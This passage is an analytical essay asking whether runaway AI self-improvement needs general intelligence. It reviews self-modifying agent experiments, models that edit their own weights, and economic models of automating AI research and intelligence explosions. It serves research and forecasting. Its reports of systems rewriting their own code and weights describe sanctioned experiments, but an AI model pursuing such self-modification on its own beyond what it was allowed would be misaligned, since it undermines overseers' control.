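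More importantly, the agents' ability to improve carried over to a new task. The researchers used agents that had developed on paper review and robot training to build graders for mathematics-olympiad solutions. These agents produced much better graders within 50 attempts, while the original agent made almost no progress. They had acquired methods that help with any such project, such as keeping a memory and tracking performance. This is "getting better at getting better" in Yampolskiy's sense. But the model, the tests and the rule for choosing parent agents were all fixed, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

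The company Weco AI tested for acceleration more directly. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its system AIDE², which rewrites an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training models and designing scaffolds. The system keeps or discards each rewrite based on its score on hidden test data. Every version gets the same budget, so a higher score reflects better research rather than a larger budget. In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the human-designed one on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which had played no part in the selection.

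Srikanth and colleagues reasoned that progress would speed up only if the improved agent was better at running the improvement process than the agent that had produced it. In what they called the ignition test, they ran the process three times with an improved agent in charge and three times with the human-designed one, all from the same starting point. The average final score was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one. The improved agent appeared to reach its score in about half as many steps, but three runs each were too few to confirm this, and more would have been prohibitively expensive. AIDE² therefore shows that an agent can become better at research, but leaves open whether it also becomes better at improving research agents.

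The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, chooses parent agents by how well their descendants are likely to do. Its results show that an agent's present score can be a poor guide to what its descendants achieve, according to *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

### Models that change themselves

A scaffold can only draw out what its model can already do, so a loop that also changes the model should improve more. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *MetaRSI / RSI2*. It can create training data, edit the scaffold or retrain the model, and it decides which to do next. A higher level of the system revises the rules for making these decisions. The system uses the same model for every role, so the gains cannot come from a stronger teacher.

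Liu and colleagues report a comparison that isolates the effect of this higher level. In the second round, the score rose by 7.2 points with revised rules and by 4.9 without them. After five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. Revising the rules had made the improver more effective. Yet in both cases the gains shrank from round to round instead of accelerating. Some shrinkage is expected on any test with a maximum score, because the remaining questions tend to be the hardest.

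In November 2026 three studies went further and let models edit their own parameters without any training. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, the purest case of a model improving itself, Zhang and Li (2026) gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its own internals and had it write programs that altered them. The model compared its internal activity when it answered correctly and incorrectly, and edits were kept or discarded based on a hidden test. Over five generations, its accuracy on separate mathematics problems rose from 76.3% to 77.75%, one of the smallest gains.

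The other two studies differ on how capable a model must be to improve itself. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) found that in one family of models, only the largest improved itself, while smaller ones made no edit or made themselves worse. *Self-WSP* (2026) got some improvement from a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, although many of the edits the model kept made it worse. If there is a capability threshold for this kind of self-improvement, it probably depends on the method and on how reliably the test catches bad edits.

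Loops that retrain a model can also stall for lack of useful feedback. If a model gets nearly every practice question right, the questions no longer reveal what to fix. Whenever progress stops, *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) moves to finer diagnosis, then harder questions, then related tasks. Training on a model's own output also risks model collapse, in which errors build up over the generations. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), self-improvement loops usually level off quickly.

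### Was narrowness what stopped them?

The record contains no runaway self-improvement, either by narrow systems, as the third premise would predict, or by systems with a general-purpose model. Without at least one case in which it happened, the record cannot show what runaway self-improvement requires. It does show that including a general-purpose model was not enough to produce it in these experiments.

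Breadth did help. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve both worked on matrix multiplication, and AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting in 56 years. It also improved on the best known solutions to about a fifth of more than 50 other mathematical problems, which AlphaTensor could not have attempted. But the two systems differ in more than breadth. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) points out that AlphaTensor was a specialised network trained by reinforcement learning, while AlphaEvolve draws on what Gemini learned from its training data and searches in a different way.

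Experiments within a single system give clearer evidence. When Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve only a small Gemini model, it did worse. But the small model was also general-purpose, so this result shows the value of a stronger model, not necessarily a broader one. The same problem affects the finding that only the largest model in a family could repair itself, because larger models are usually better at almost everything.

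An automatic way to judge success may matter more than a model's breadth. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 recent self-improving systems and found that 69% relied on targets a machine could check, such as software tests or answer keys. They then counted 55 working loops across 22 fields. All but two were in fields where a program, a simulation or the reproduction of a known result could show whether an answer was right. Models know about as much about law and economics as they do about some fields with many loops, yet law had a single narrow loop and economics had none.

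The systems also differed in computing power, in how much of themselves they could change and in how long they ran. AIDE² ran for eight days, and the self-editing model went through five generations. Such short experiments could miss acceleration in a loop that takes months per cycle, like AlphaEvolve's effect on Gemini. None of these experiments was a fair test of the third premise. A fair test would compare two models that are equally good at AI research, only one of which is good at anything else, and give them the same budget and the same freedom to change themselves.

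The history offers one argument for breadth. When progress levelled off, people often restarted it by changing something the system could not change. Wu changed the training method for Go, DeepMind moved from a matrix-multiplication specialist to a general coding system, and *Hyperagents* let its system edit the procedure that the Darwin Gödel Machine had to leave fixed. Recognising that the search space is the problem may take wider knowledge than searching it does. But *Hyperagents* only gave the system permission to edit more of its own code, and the model inside did not have to become more general to use that permission.

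## How much of AI research must AI be able to do before progress feeds itself?

In every self-improving system from EURISKO to AIDE², people did part of the work, even if they only chose the task and wrote the test that scored the results. Progress should go faster as AI takes over more of that work. Economists have studied whether it would also keep accelerating by adapting their models of how an economy changes as machines take over more of its jobs. In these models, a machine's generality matters only through its effect on the automated share, the fraction of AI research work that AI can do.

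*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no critical share of AI research, such as 50% or 90%, that AI must be able to do before progress feeds itself. In its model, the outcome depends on how fast the human share of the work shrinks as AI improves, and how fast AI gets cheaper to run.

### Research effort and harder ideas

Tadepalli starts from an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

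yearly improvement in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of AI technology.
- R is research effort, measured in human researchers or their equivalent.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort gives only about 1.4 times the progress, because people working at the same time often discover the same things.
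- β, which is above 0, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology advances.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

If research effort stays the same, the growth rate falls as A rises. When λ and β are both 1, for example, doubling A halves the growth rate, so effort must double to keep growth steady. AI developers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting a poor balance between model size and the amount of data, which can each be done only once. They have kept progress going partly by hiring, with staff at the leading companies growing about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022.

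Acceleration is self-sustaining only if it continues without that hiring or extra chips. Better AI must then raise R enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

### The ceiling set by human-only tasks

The simplest way to include AI in the equation is to count each AI researcher as some number of human researchers and add them up. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same arithmetic, enough copies of a weak AI would be able to replace a strong one.

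Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks, some of which AI cannot do at all. The method comes from Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, who call the tasks that still need people "weak links". Three quantities determine how far these tasks hold research back:

- L is the amount of human labour.
- a is the automated share, so 1 − a is the human-only share.
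- s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another.

If s is 0, tasks cannot replace one another at all, and a project with superb code but no experiments produces nothing. If s is 1 or more, enough work on some tasks can make up for almost any shortage on the rest. Tadepalli assumes a value between 0 and 1. Writing r for the effort that goes into a single task, total research effort is

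R = (average of r^((s−1)/s) over all tasks)^(s/(s−1))

Both exponents are negative when s is below 1. A neglected task therefore makes the average large and the total small, while a task with unlimited effort adds nothing to the average. This gives the most that research can achieve when AI labour is unlimited:

1. Every automated task receives unlimited effort, so it drops out of the average.
2. People leave those tasks to AI and divide their labour among the others, each of which receives L ÷ (1 − a).
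3. The average is then (1 − a) × (L ÷ (1 − a))^((s−1)/s).
4. Raising this to the power s/(s−1) gives the ceiling:

ceiling = L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1−s))

When s is 0, the ceiling is L ÷ (1 − a), which is Amdahl's law for an infinitely fast component. Automating half of research then at most doubles its output, because people can spend twice as much time on the other half. Automating 90% increases output at most tenfold.

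The ceiling rises steeply if tasks can partly replace one another. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for s, a value from Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy. The ceiling is then about 5.9 times human output when half of research is automated, and about 366 times when 90% is automated.

Real AI labour is limited. Let X be its amount, in the same units as L. As long as a is no more than X ÷ (L + X), research effort is

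R = (a^(1/s) × X^((s−1)/s) + (1−a)^(1/s) × L^((s−1)/s))^(s/(s−1))

Beyond that point it is L + X. The table's last column shows the result when AI labour is worth nine times human labour. All figures are multiples of what people would produce alone.

| Automated share | Ceiling, s = 0 | Ceiling, s = 0.61 | Output with nine times as much AI labour as human labour, s = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
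| 90% | 10 | 366 | 10 |
| 99% | 100 | about 134,000 | 10 |

Being able to do more of the tasks lets AI speed up research only if there is enough AI labour to do them. With one unit of human labour and nine of AI labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% multiplies the ceiling by more than 300 but adds nothing to output. The total is ten units of labour in both cases, and if AI had to cover more than 90% of the tasks, it would be spread so thinly that people would do better to help with some of them.

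### Two conditions for acceleration

With a fixed stock of chips, the amount of AI labour can grow only through efficiency, the research output that one unit of computing power yields on tasks AI can already do. Tadepalli assumes that a 1% rise in A increases efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share by μ%. AI labour then grows in proportion to A^η, and the ceiling in proportion to A^(μ/(1−s)). In the long run, research effort follows the slower of the two. The growth rate of A keeps rising only if both outpace the growing difficulty of ideas:

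- efficiency condition: λη > β
- capability condition: λμ > (1 − s)β

If only the efficiency condition holds, the AI workforce keeps expanding but can do few new tasks, and progress slows to the pace of the people doing the rest. Economists call this a Baumol effect. If only the capability condition holds, AI learns to do more and more tasks, but its workforce grows too slowly to take advantage.

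Neither condition requires a to reach a particular value. In this model, there is always some research that only people can do. A field that was 99% automated would eventually slow down if the last 1% never shrank, while a field that was 60% automated could keep accelerating if the other 40% shrank fast enough with each advance in AI. The third premise, that runaway self-improvement needs general intelligence, suggests that a machine must first reach a certain level, whereas Tadepalli's model requires AI's breadth within AI research to keep growing fast enough.

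The conditions describe the long run. They cannot give the date, or the automated share, at which acceleration would start.

### Estimates from recent progress

A has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η, μ and β separately. Tadepalli avoids the problem by using ratios of growth rates:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research input

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − s) × growth of research input)

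For progress to feed itself, each ratio of returns to research has to be above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) explains that if doubling the number of researchers also doubles the efficiency of AI software, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples the efficiency, they are 2. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Ajeya Cotra's terms, "foom" if progress speeds up and "fizzle" if it slows down.

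Tadepalli measures efficiency mainly by the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. Excluding hardware improvements, the computing power needed has fallen by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Averaging this with three slower estimates from model training gives a factor of about 2.5 a year, while staff has grown by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, so doubling all the research done so far would make AI about 2.1 times as efficient. To sustain the next doubling, AI has to become at least twice as efficient.

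The capability side is harder because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks, let alone a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli estimates the change in the automated share from time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, tracks this figure for leading models. The estimate has four steps:

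1. Arrange research tasks by how long a skilled person needs for them.
2. Assume that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer.
3. Work out how much of all working time goes into long tasks. Tadepalli used 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing, and concluded that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains.
4. Count only the growth in time horizons that comes from better software, about 46% of the total, because the model holds computing power fixed.

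If people still had to do half of all research work, one doubling of AI's time horizon would reduce their share to about 20%, and another to about 8%. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Better software alone would have doubled them about every 285 days, a rate at which the human-only share shrinks by nearly 70% a year. Capability returns of 1 would require it to shrink by only about 28% a year. Dividing the continuous rate behind the first percentage by the one behind the second gives capability returns of 3.45.

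Both central estimates therefore pass, one easily and the other barely. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, which in this model means runaway growth. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate that probability.

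Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. No draws ran away in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% did in the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli infers that a government that wants to prevent an explosion should try to slow efficiency progress, and that lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough at the central estimate.

### How much the estimates can bear

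The four estimates of efficiency progress differ widely. Used alone, the highest would put the efficiency returns at about 1.4 and the lowest at about 0.1. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older neural network designs with and without later inventions. They found that nearly all the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. If that remains true, a company that stopped adding computing power would also lose most of its efficiency progress.

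Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less gloomy explanation. Researchers may have found methods that suit ever larger training runs because their employers were paying for such runs. If computing power were fixed, they would look for other methods. No leading company has tried fixing it, so the past rate of efficiency progress is an uncertain guide to the situation Tadepalli is modelling.

The estimate of capability returns is less robust than it looks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the estimate of how work is distributed among long tasks depends on those 15. Including all tasks above one hour lowers the returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. There is also no direct estimate of s, and setting it to 0 has a similar effect. Both changes together lower the returns to about 0.5, well below the threshold.

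METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, unlike decisions about what to research next. If such decisions are hard to automate even when they take little time, the human-only share will shrink more slowly than time horizons suggest. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. Epoch AI's trials on its own work support this concern, since models did worst at tasks requiring judgement. Tadepalli's conclusion that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, the input that limits the whole process, is therefore less certain than the 80% figure implies.

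Some factors the model omits would instead make runaway growth more likely. Within a task, the model treats quality as quantity, so an AI far better than any human at choosing research directions counts only as a larger number of adequate AIs. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. The model also assumes that μ and η stay constant, and it cannot describe what would happen if AI took over research completely.

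### Why other models start from full automation

Aghion and his co-authors reached a stricter conclusion with almost the same mathematics. In their model, a single rise in the automated share raises research output but normally leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer tasks each year, and growth can remain exponential but does not accelerate. As long as s is below 1, growth explodes only when machines can do every task.

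The results differ because Aghion and colleagues automate a fixed share of the remaining tasks each year, say a tenth, however fast research goes, whereas Tadepalli ties the human-only share to A. In Tadepalli's model, faster progress in AI therefore also means faster automation, which speeds up progress in turn. This seems the better assumption for AI research, since the research produces the technology that does the automating. But it requires the last tasks to be as easy to automate as the earlier ones. If they turn out to be much harder, μ will fall, and the weak links will matter as much as Aghion and his co-authors thought.

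They also found that if s is exactly 1, growth can explode even when machines do only some of the tasks. In one of their examples, machines do half the work in both research and the rest of the economy, and incomes become infinite in finite time if new ideas raise output strongly enough. Whether full automation is necessary therefore depends on how easily research tasks can replace one another, and there is hardly any evidence about that.

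Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start with a human-only share of zero. They imagine a system that can do everything from choosing a research question to testing a new model. They argue that soon after developing it, a company could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which would make progress much faster. Progress would then keep accelerating only if the returns to software research were above 1, and they judge from several fields of computing that the returns probably are.

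*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from the same assumption and treats the initial jump and the later returns as separate quantities. Tadepalli lists its central estimate of the returns as 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and also lists an estimate of 0.83 from computer chess. Full automation satisfies the capability condition, but the efficiency condition still has to be met. An AI that could do everything a human AI researcher does might therefore make research much faster, but progress could still slow down afterwards.

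### Experiments as a bottleneck

All of this concerns the labour of thinking, planning and coding, but AI research also needs computing power to test ideas, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. Whitfill and Wu (2025) focus on computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They assume an AI that can fully replace human researchers, and ask whether more thinking can make up for a fixed supply of experiments.

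More AI labour might make up for limited computing power, because a clever researcher can choose experiments better and learn more from small ones. In that case the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power would be above 1, and an explosion would be possible if returns to research were high enough. If the elasticity is below 1, AI labour can raise research effort only up to a limit. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as the technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

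They estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond by using far more computing per employee, computing can presumably replace employees. The estimate was 2.58, well above the threshold.

Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of AI models. Perhaps the useful measure is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its best model, and each of those becomes more expensive as that model grows. With this change, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is worthless without extra experiments.

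Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both rest on 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a proportion they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, and final training runs 10%. Using the wrong proportion would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

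The disagreement about experiments is about how large they must be. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, as they have in the past, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. That works if experiments stay the same size, but a company that uses better algorithms to build a more advanced model may need more advanced experiments too. Whitfill and Wu note that the same algorithms improve the model and the experiments equally. The number of experiments at the leading edge then stays the same. Better algorithms can make up for a fixed stock of chips only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments that fall further and further behind the best model.

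Tadepalli's result also depends on whether computing used for experiments counts as a research input alongside staff. If it does, inputs grew faster for the same past progress, so the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.8. That takes them from just above the threshold for self-sustaining progress to below it. This version of the calculation is at the edge of Tadepalli's range, but it is at least as reasonable as counting staff alone.

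In practice, companies' computing power also grows. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model and find that it could produce acceleration even when the software loop alone could not. It would be slower than the software loop because chips and data centres take time to build.

### The time each cycle takes

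The equations above treat progress as continuous, with every small gain immediately helping to produce the next. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objects that real improvement comes in steps, because a company has to design, train and test a new model before the model can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

In the smooth version, growth that keeps accelerating in the way Tadepalli describes reaches infinity on a definite date. If progress comes in steps, this can happen only if infinitely many steps fit into a finite period, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough. Suppose cycle n takes 12 ÷ n months, so that the first takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 3. Ten cycles take about 35 months and a hundred take about 62, but the total grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many are complete.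 If cycle n took 12 ÷ n² months instead, all of them would fit into 20 months.

The size of the gain in each cycle matters far less than how quickly the cycles shorten. Ord proves that if cycles never get shorter than some minimum, even huge improvements cannot reach infinity in finite time. Tiny improvements can, provided the cycles shrink fast enough and the gains add up without limit. He thinks a minimum is very likely. Redesigning a scaffold can take seconds, but training a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would probably run out of improvements while the slow ones continued.

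If cycles have a minimum length and each one improves AI by about the same percentage, which Ord finds quite plausible, an explosion might pass through several phases. At first, growth would be exponential at the speed of human research. As AI took over the research, the cycles would get shorter and the growth rate would climb. Once the cycles reached their minimum length, growth would be exponential again at a much higher rate, and it would finally level off as AI approached some limit.

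Ord's argument from a minimum cycle time counts against the literal infinity in the equations, but it offers little reassurance, because runaway self-improvement does not require infinite growth. If each cycle took a month and doubled the technology, A would be about 4,000 times higher after a year. Ord himself stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year and leave society very little time to respond.

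Ord's analysis also implies that a few years of figures can be evidence for or against an explosion but can't settle the question, because whether growth eventually explodes depends on the whole future course of the feedback loop. For example, if a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the growth would be faster than exponential, yet the pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the cycles were getting shorter.

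### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Tadepalli's calculation asks where current trends would lead in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already self-sustaining. Their model has no list of tasks and no automated share. It follows a single chain, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI increases research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The condition for acceleration is that three factors multiply to more than 1:

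returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

For the first factor they use 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. For the third they use 6.5, based on the relation between training computing power and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which means that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to the index. The middle factor must then be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

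One estimate of the actual effect compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. That is less than the required 15%, which would have produced about a ninefold gain.

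The fourfold figure is probably too high. It is the staff's own estimate, and research also depends on computing power, so it does not speed up as much as people's work does. If productivity only doubled, the result would be just over 4% a point. On this evidence, the loop was not self-sustaining over that period.

The required 15% is no more certain than the 9%. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from 1.5 to 10 times. With everything else unchanged, a factor of 10 would lower the requirement to about 7%, which the fourfold gain would meet, while a factor of 1.5 would raise it to about 42%. The ECI may also be the wrong measure, since a model could get better at AI research without gaining much on a general index. Cunningham and colleagues elsewhere separate skill at AI research from broader ability.

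The 9% is also an average over a period in which the effect was probably increasing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 10 of the 16 points, the effect would be about 15% a point, right at the threshold.

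## Could skill at AI research alone be enough?

To keep improving itself, an AI has to be good at AI research, but it isn't obvious that it also has to be able to cook, negotiate or command troops. This is the most serious objection to the third premise, because someone who raises it can accept that runaway self-improvement takes great ability and deny only that the ability must be general. An AI that could do nothing but build its own successor would still meet Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement.

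AI research may also be among the first kinds of skilled work that machines take over. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains why: the work is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, AI companies know it better than they know other kinds of work, and a company that automated it would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Developers therefore have the means and a motive to build an AI that is better at AI research than at most other things.

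### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues model the objection with two kinds of capability. Narrow capability helps find better algorithms, while broad capability produces value in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research.

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of ability takes half as much computing power to train. With the number of researchers and chips fixed, progress in A keeps speeding up if

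effect of A on new improvements + (effect of A on narrow capability × effect of narrow capability on new improvements) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity. The first measures how much past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. Broad capability is not one of the three effects, so it makes no difference whether the AI can also do other work, such as writing a legal brief. If the three effects are 0.3, 2 and 0.5, the left side is 1.3, and each doubling of A raises its growth rate by about 23%.

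Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much of each gain in algorithms carries over to other work, and that proportion can change. Suppose a 1% gain in A at first raises broad capability by 1%. If this figure falls by 10% with every doubling of A, broad capability still grows about 11% faster after each doubling. If it falls by 30%, the growth of broad capability slows by about 14% per doubling, even though algorithms are improving faster and faster.

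Cunningham and colleagues think the proportion could fall for lack of data. More computing power might make AI better than humans at improving algorithms, but not at practical work where there is little data to learn from. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. In fields such as biology, Chan and colleagues note, feedback may be slower, noisier or more expensive.

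The model shows that a narrow acceleration is coherent, but not that it would happen, because it assumes the split between the two kinds of ability, which Cunningham and colleagues call a strong simplification. They find it plausible that a "narrow" acceleration would extend to many tasks whose results a program can check quickly, including coding and many parts of mathematics. Today's models also tend to improve at many things together. An AI that was excellent at AI research and very poor at everything else would be unlike any leading model so far, though a company might get closer to one by training mainly on research tasks.

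### Growth spurts

An AI can also be too narrow within AI research. If it improves only some components of AI development, Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts. They give the case of two necessary processes whose computing costs add. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the first process costs 20 units of computing and the second costs 80, and AI can improve only the second. Overall progress then keeps accelerating as long as

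own feedback + (loop strength × cost share) − (1 − cost share) > 1

- Own feedback is the effect of the second process's efficiency on further improvements to it.
- Loop strength is the effect of overall efficiency on AI's ability, multiplied by the effect of that ability on improvements to the second process.
- The cost share is the second process's share of the total cost.

The cost share matters because a 1% gain in a process that makes up 80% of the cost raises overall efficiency by 0.8%, but the same gain adds only 0.2% once the share falls to 20%. The subtraction in the formula accounts for the share continuing to fall. The table uses invented values of 0.4 for own feedback and 2.4 for loop strength to show what happens as AI keeps halving the cost of the second process.

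| Cost of second process | Total cost | Cost share | Overall efficiency (start = 1) | Left side of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 80% | 1 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 60 | 67% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 40 | 50% | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 30 | 33% | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 20% | 4 | 0.1 |

Progress accelerates through the first two halvings and then slows. Amdahl's law limits overall efficiency to five times its starting value, and the shrinking share also weakens the feedback that was driving progress. At the third halving, the AI continues to get faster at improving the second process, so a company that tracked only that process would still see acceleration after overall progress had begun to slow.

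Progress can pick up again if AI starts to improve the first process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making trained models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. If architectures are the neglected process, faster code cannot prevent the stall. Runaway self-improvement would then require an AI with skills broad enough to improve every part of AI development that takes substantial resources, but it would not require skills outside AI research. Tadepalli's model has a similar requirement, that the human-only share of research keep shrinking.

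In a research note on the model's implications for METR (2026), two of the economists behind it, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, list reasons an acceleration might fade. These include both kinds of narrowness, as well as shortages of data and computing power. They do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Drexler's services

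Even if AI research requires a broad range of skills, no single system needs to have them all. Eric Drexler made the fullest case for this in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (Drexler, 2019). He describes AI development as a set of services, each of which does a limited task for a person or another program. One service might devise training algorithms, while others build benchmarks, search for network designs, lay out chips or test products.

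In Drexler's account, developers automate these tasks one at a time. Each new tool speeds up work on the next, until AI does nearly all of it. But in 2019 he thought people would still have to define new search spaces and supply the fundamental ideas for some time.

Drexler compares a system of AI services to a large company. A chemical manufacturer employs chemists, accountants and engineers, who need to know little about one another's subjects, and together they do what no individual could. To coordinate AI services, he suggests representing tasks and services as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar things lie close together. A request goes to the nearest suitable service. If there is none, a slower service trains a new one, and if that fails, an AI-development system looks for new network designs, training methods and data.

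Noam Shazeer and colleagues built something similar inside a single translation network in 2017. One component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. During training, the experts specialised in different aspects of grammar and meaning, though nobody had assigned them these roles.

Drexler concedes a lot to the third premise. He defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and concludes that a full set of integrated services "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence", even without a general agent. A defender of the third premise could accept all this, since the premise does not require the intelligence to be in one machine.

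But the set becomes general only when it can provide a service for almost any task. At the start, the feedback loop needs only a small part of the set, the services that develop AI. In that case general intelligence would result from self-improvement, as in Chalmers's version of the argument. Drexler's account also reveals a gap in the second premise, which is about individual applications. Every application could remain below human level in general intelligence even if the collection reached it.

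Richard Ngo doubted that such collections would be competitive, arguing in *Comments on CAIS* (Ngo, 2019) that weaker individual services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Developments since then mostly support him. When Drexler wrote, translating, recognising faces and playing Go each took a separate network, and he thought it would be surprising if one design proved best for all of them. A single language model can now do many of the jobs he divided among services.

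Drexler has since given language models a larger role, and now expects them to interpret requests, choose tools and judge results. In AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he still holds that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool", because coordinating tools is just another task. Specialised tools have mattered in AI research. Before software such as Theano automated the calculus, researchers had to work out by hand the formulas for training each family of networks. The services model remains a possible route to automated AI research without a general agent, but in current practice a general-purpose model often does the coordinating.

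### Is AI research itself a broad skill?

One reply to the objection is that nobody can be good only at AI research, because choosing questions, judging evidence and running an organisation all draw on general ability. Drexler's own list of AI development tasks includes interpreting people's requests, modelling their concerns and assessing user feedback.

How much breadth the research takes depends on what it is meant to produce. An AI that is trying to make a training program run faster only needs to time the program and check that its output is still correct. An AI that is trying to build a better legal assistant must also know, or be able to find out, what makes legal advice good. The reply is therefore much stronger against a loop that aims at broadly better AI than against one that aims at better algorithms.

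Human researchers cannot show us how much general intelligence AI research requires. Every good AI researcher so far has also been able to shop, tell a joke and look after a child, so nobody can observe the research skill on its own. The same was true of chess champions until Deep Blue, which could only play chess. The fact that only generally intelligent beings have done a job therefore does not prove that the job needs general intelligence, although a narrow system is less likely to succeed at AI research, which is far less well defined than chess.

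### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks that self-improvement is real but will not run away. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that a runaway loop requires models to be able to keep improving themselves, each generation to bring larger gains than the last, and the process not to lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, making progress more linear than exponential.

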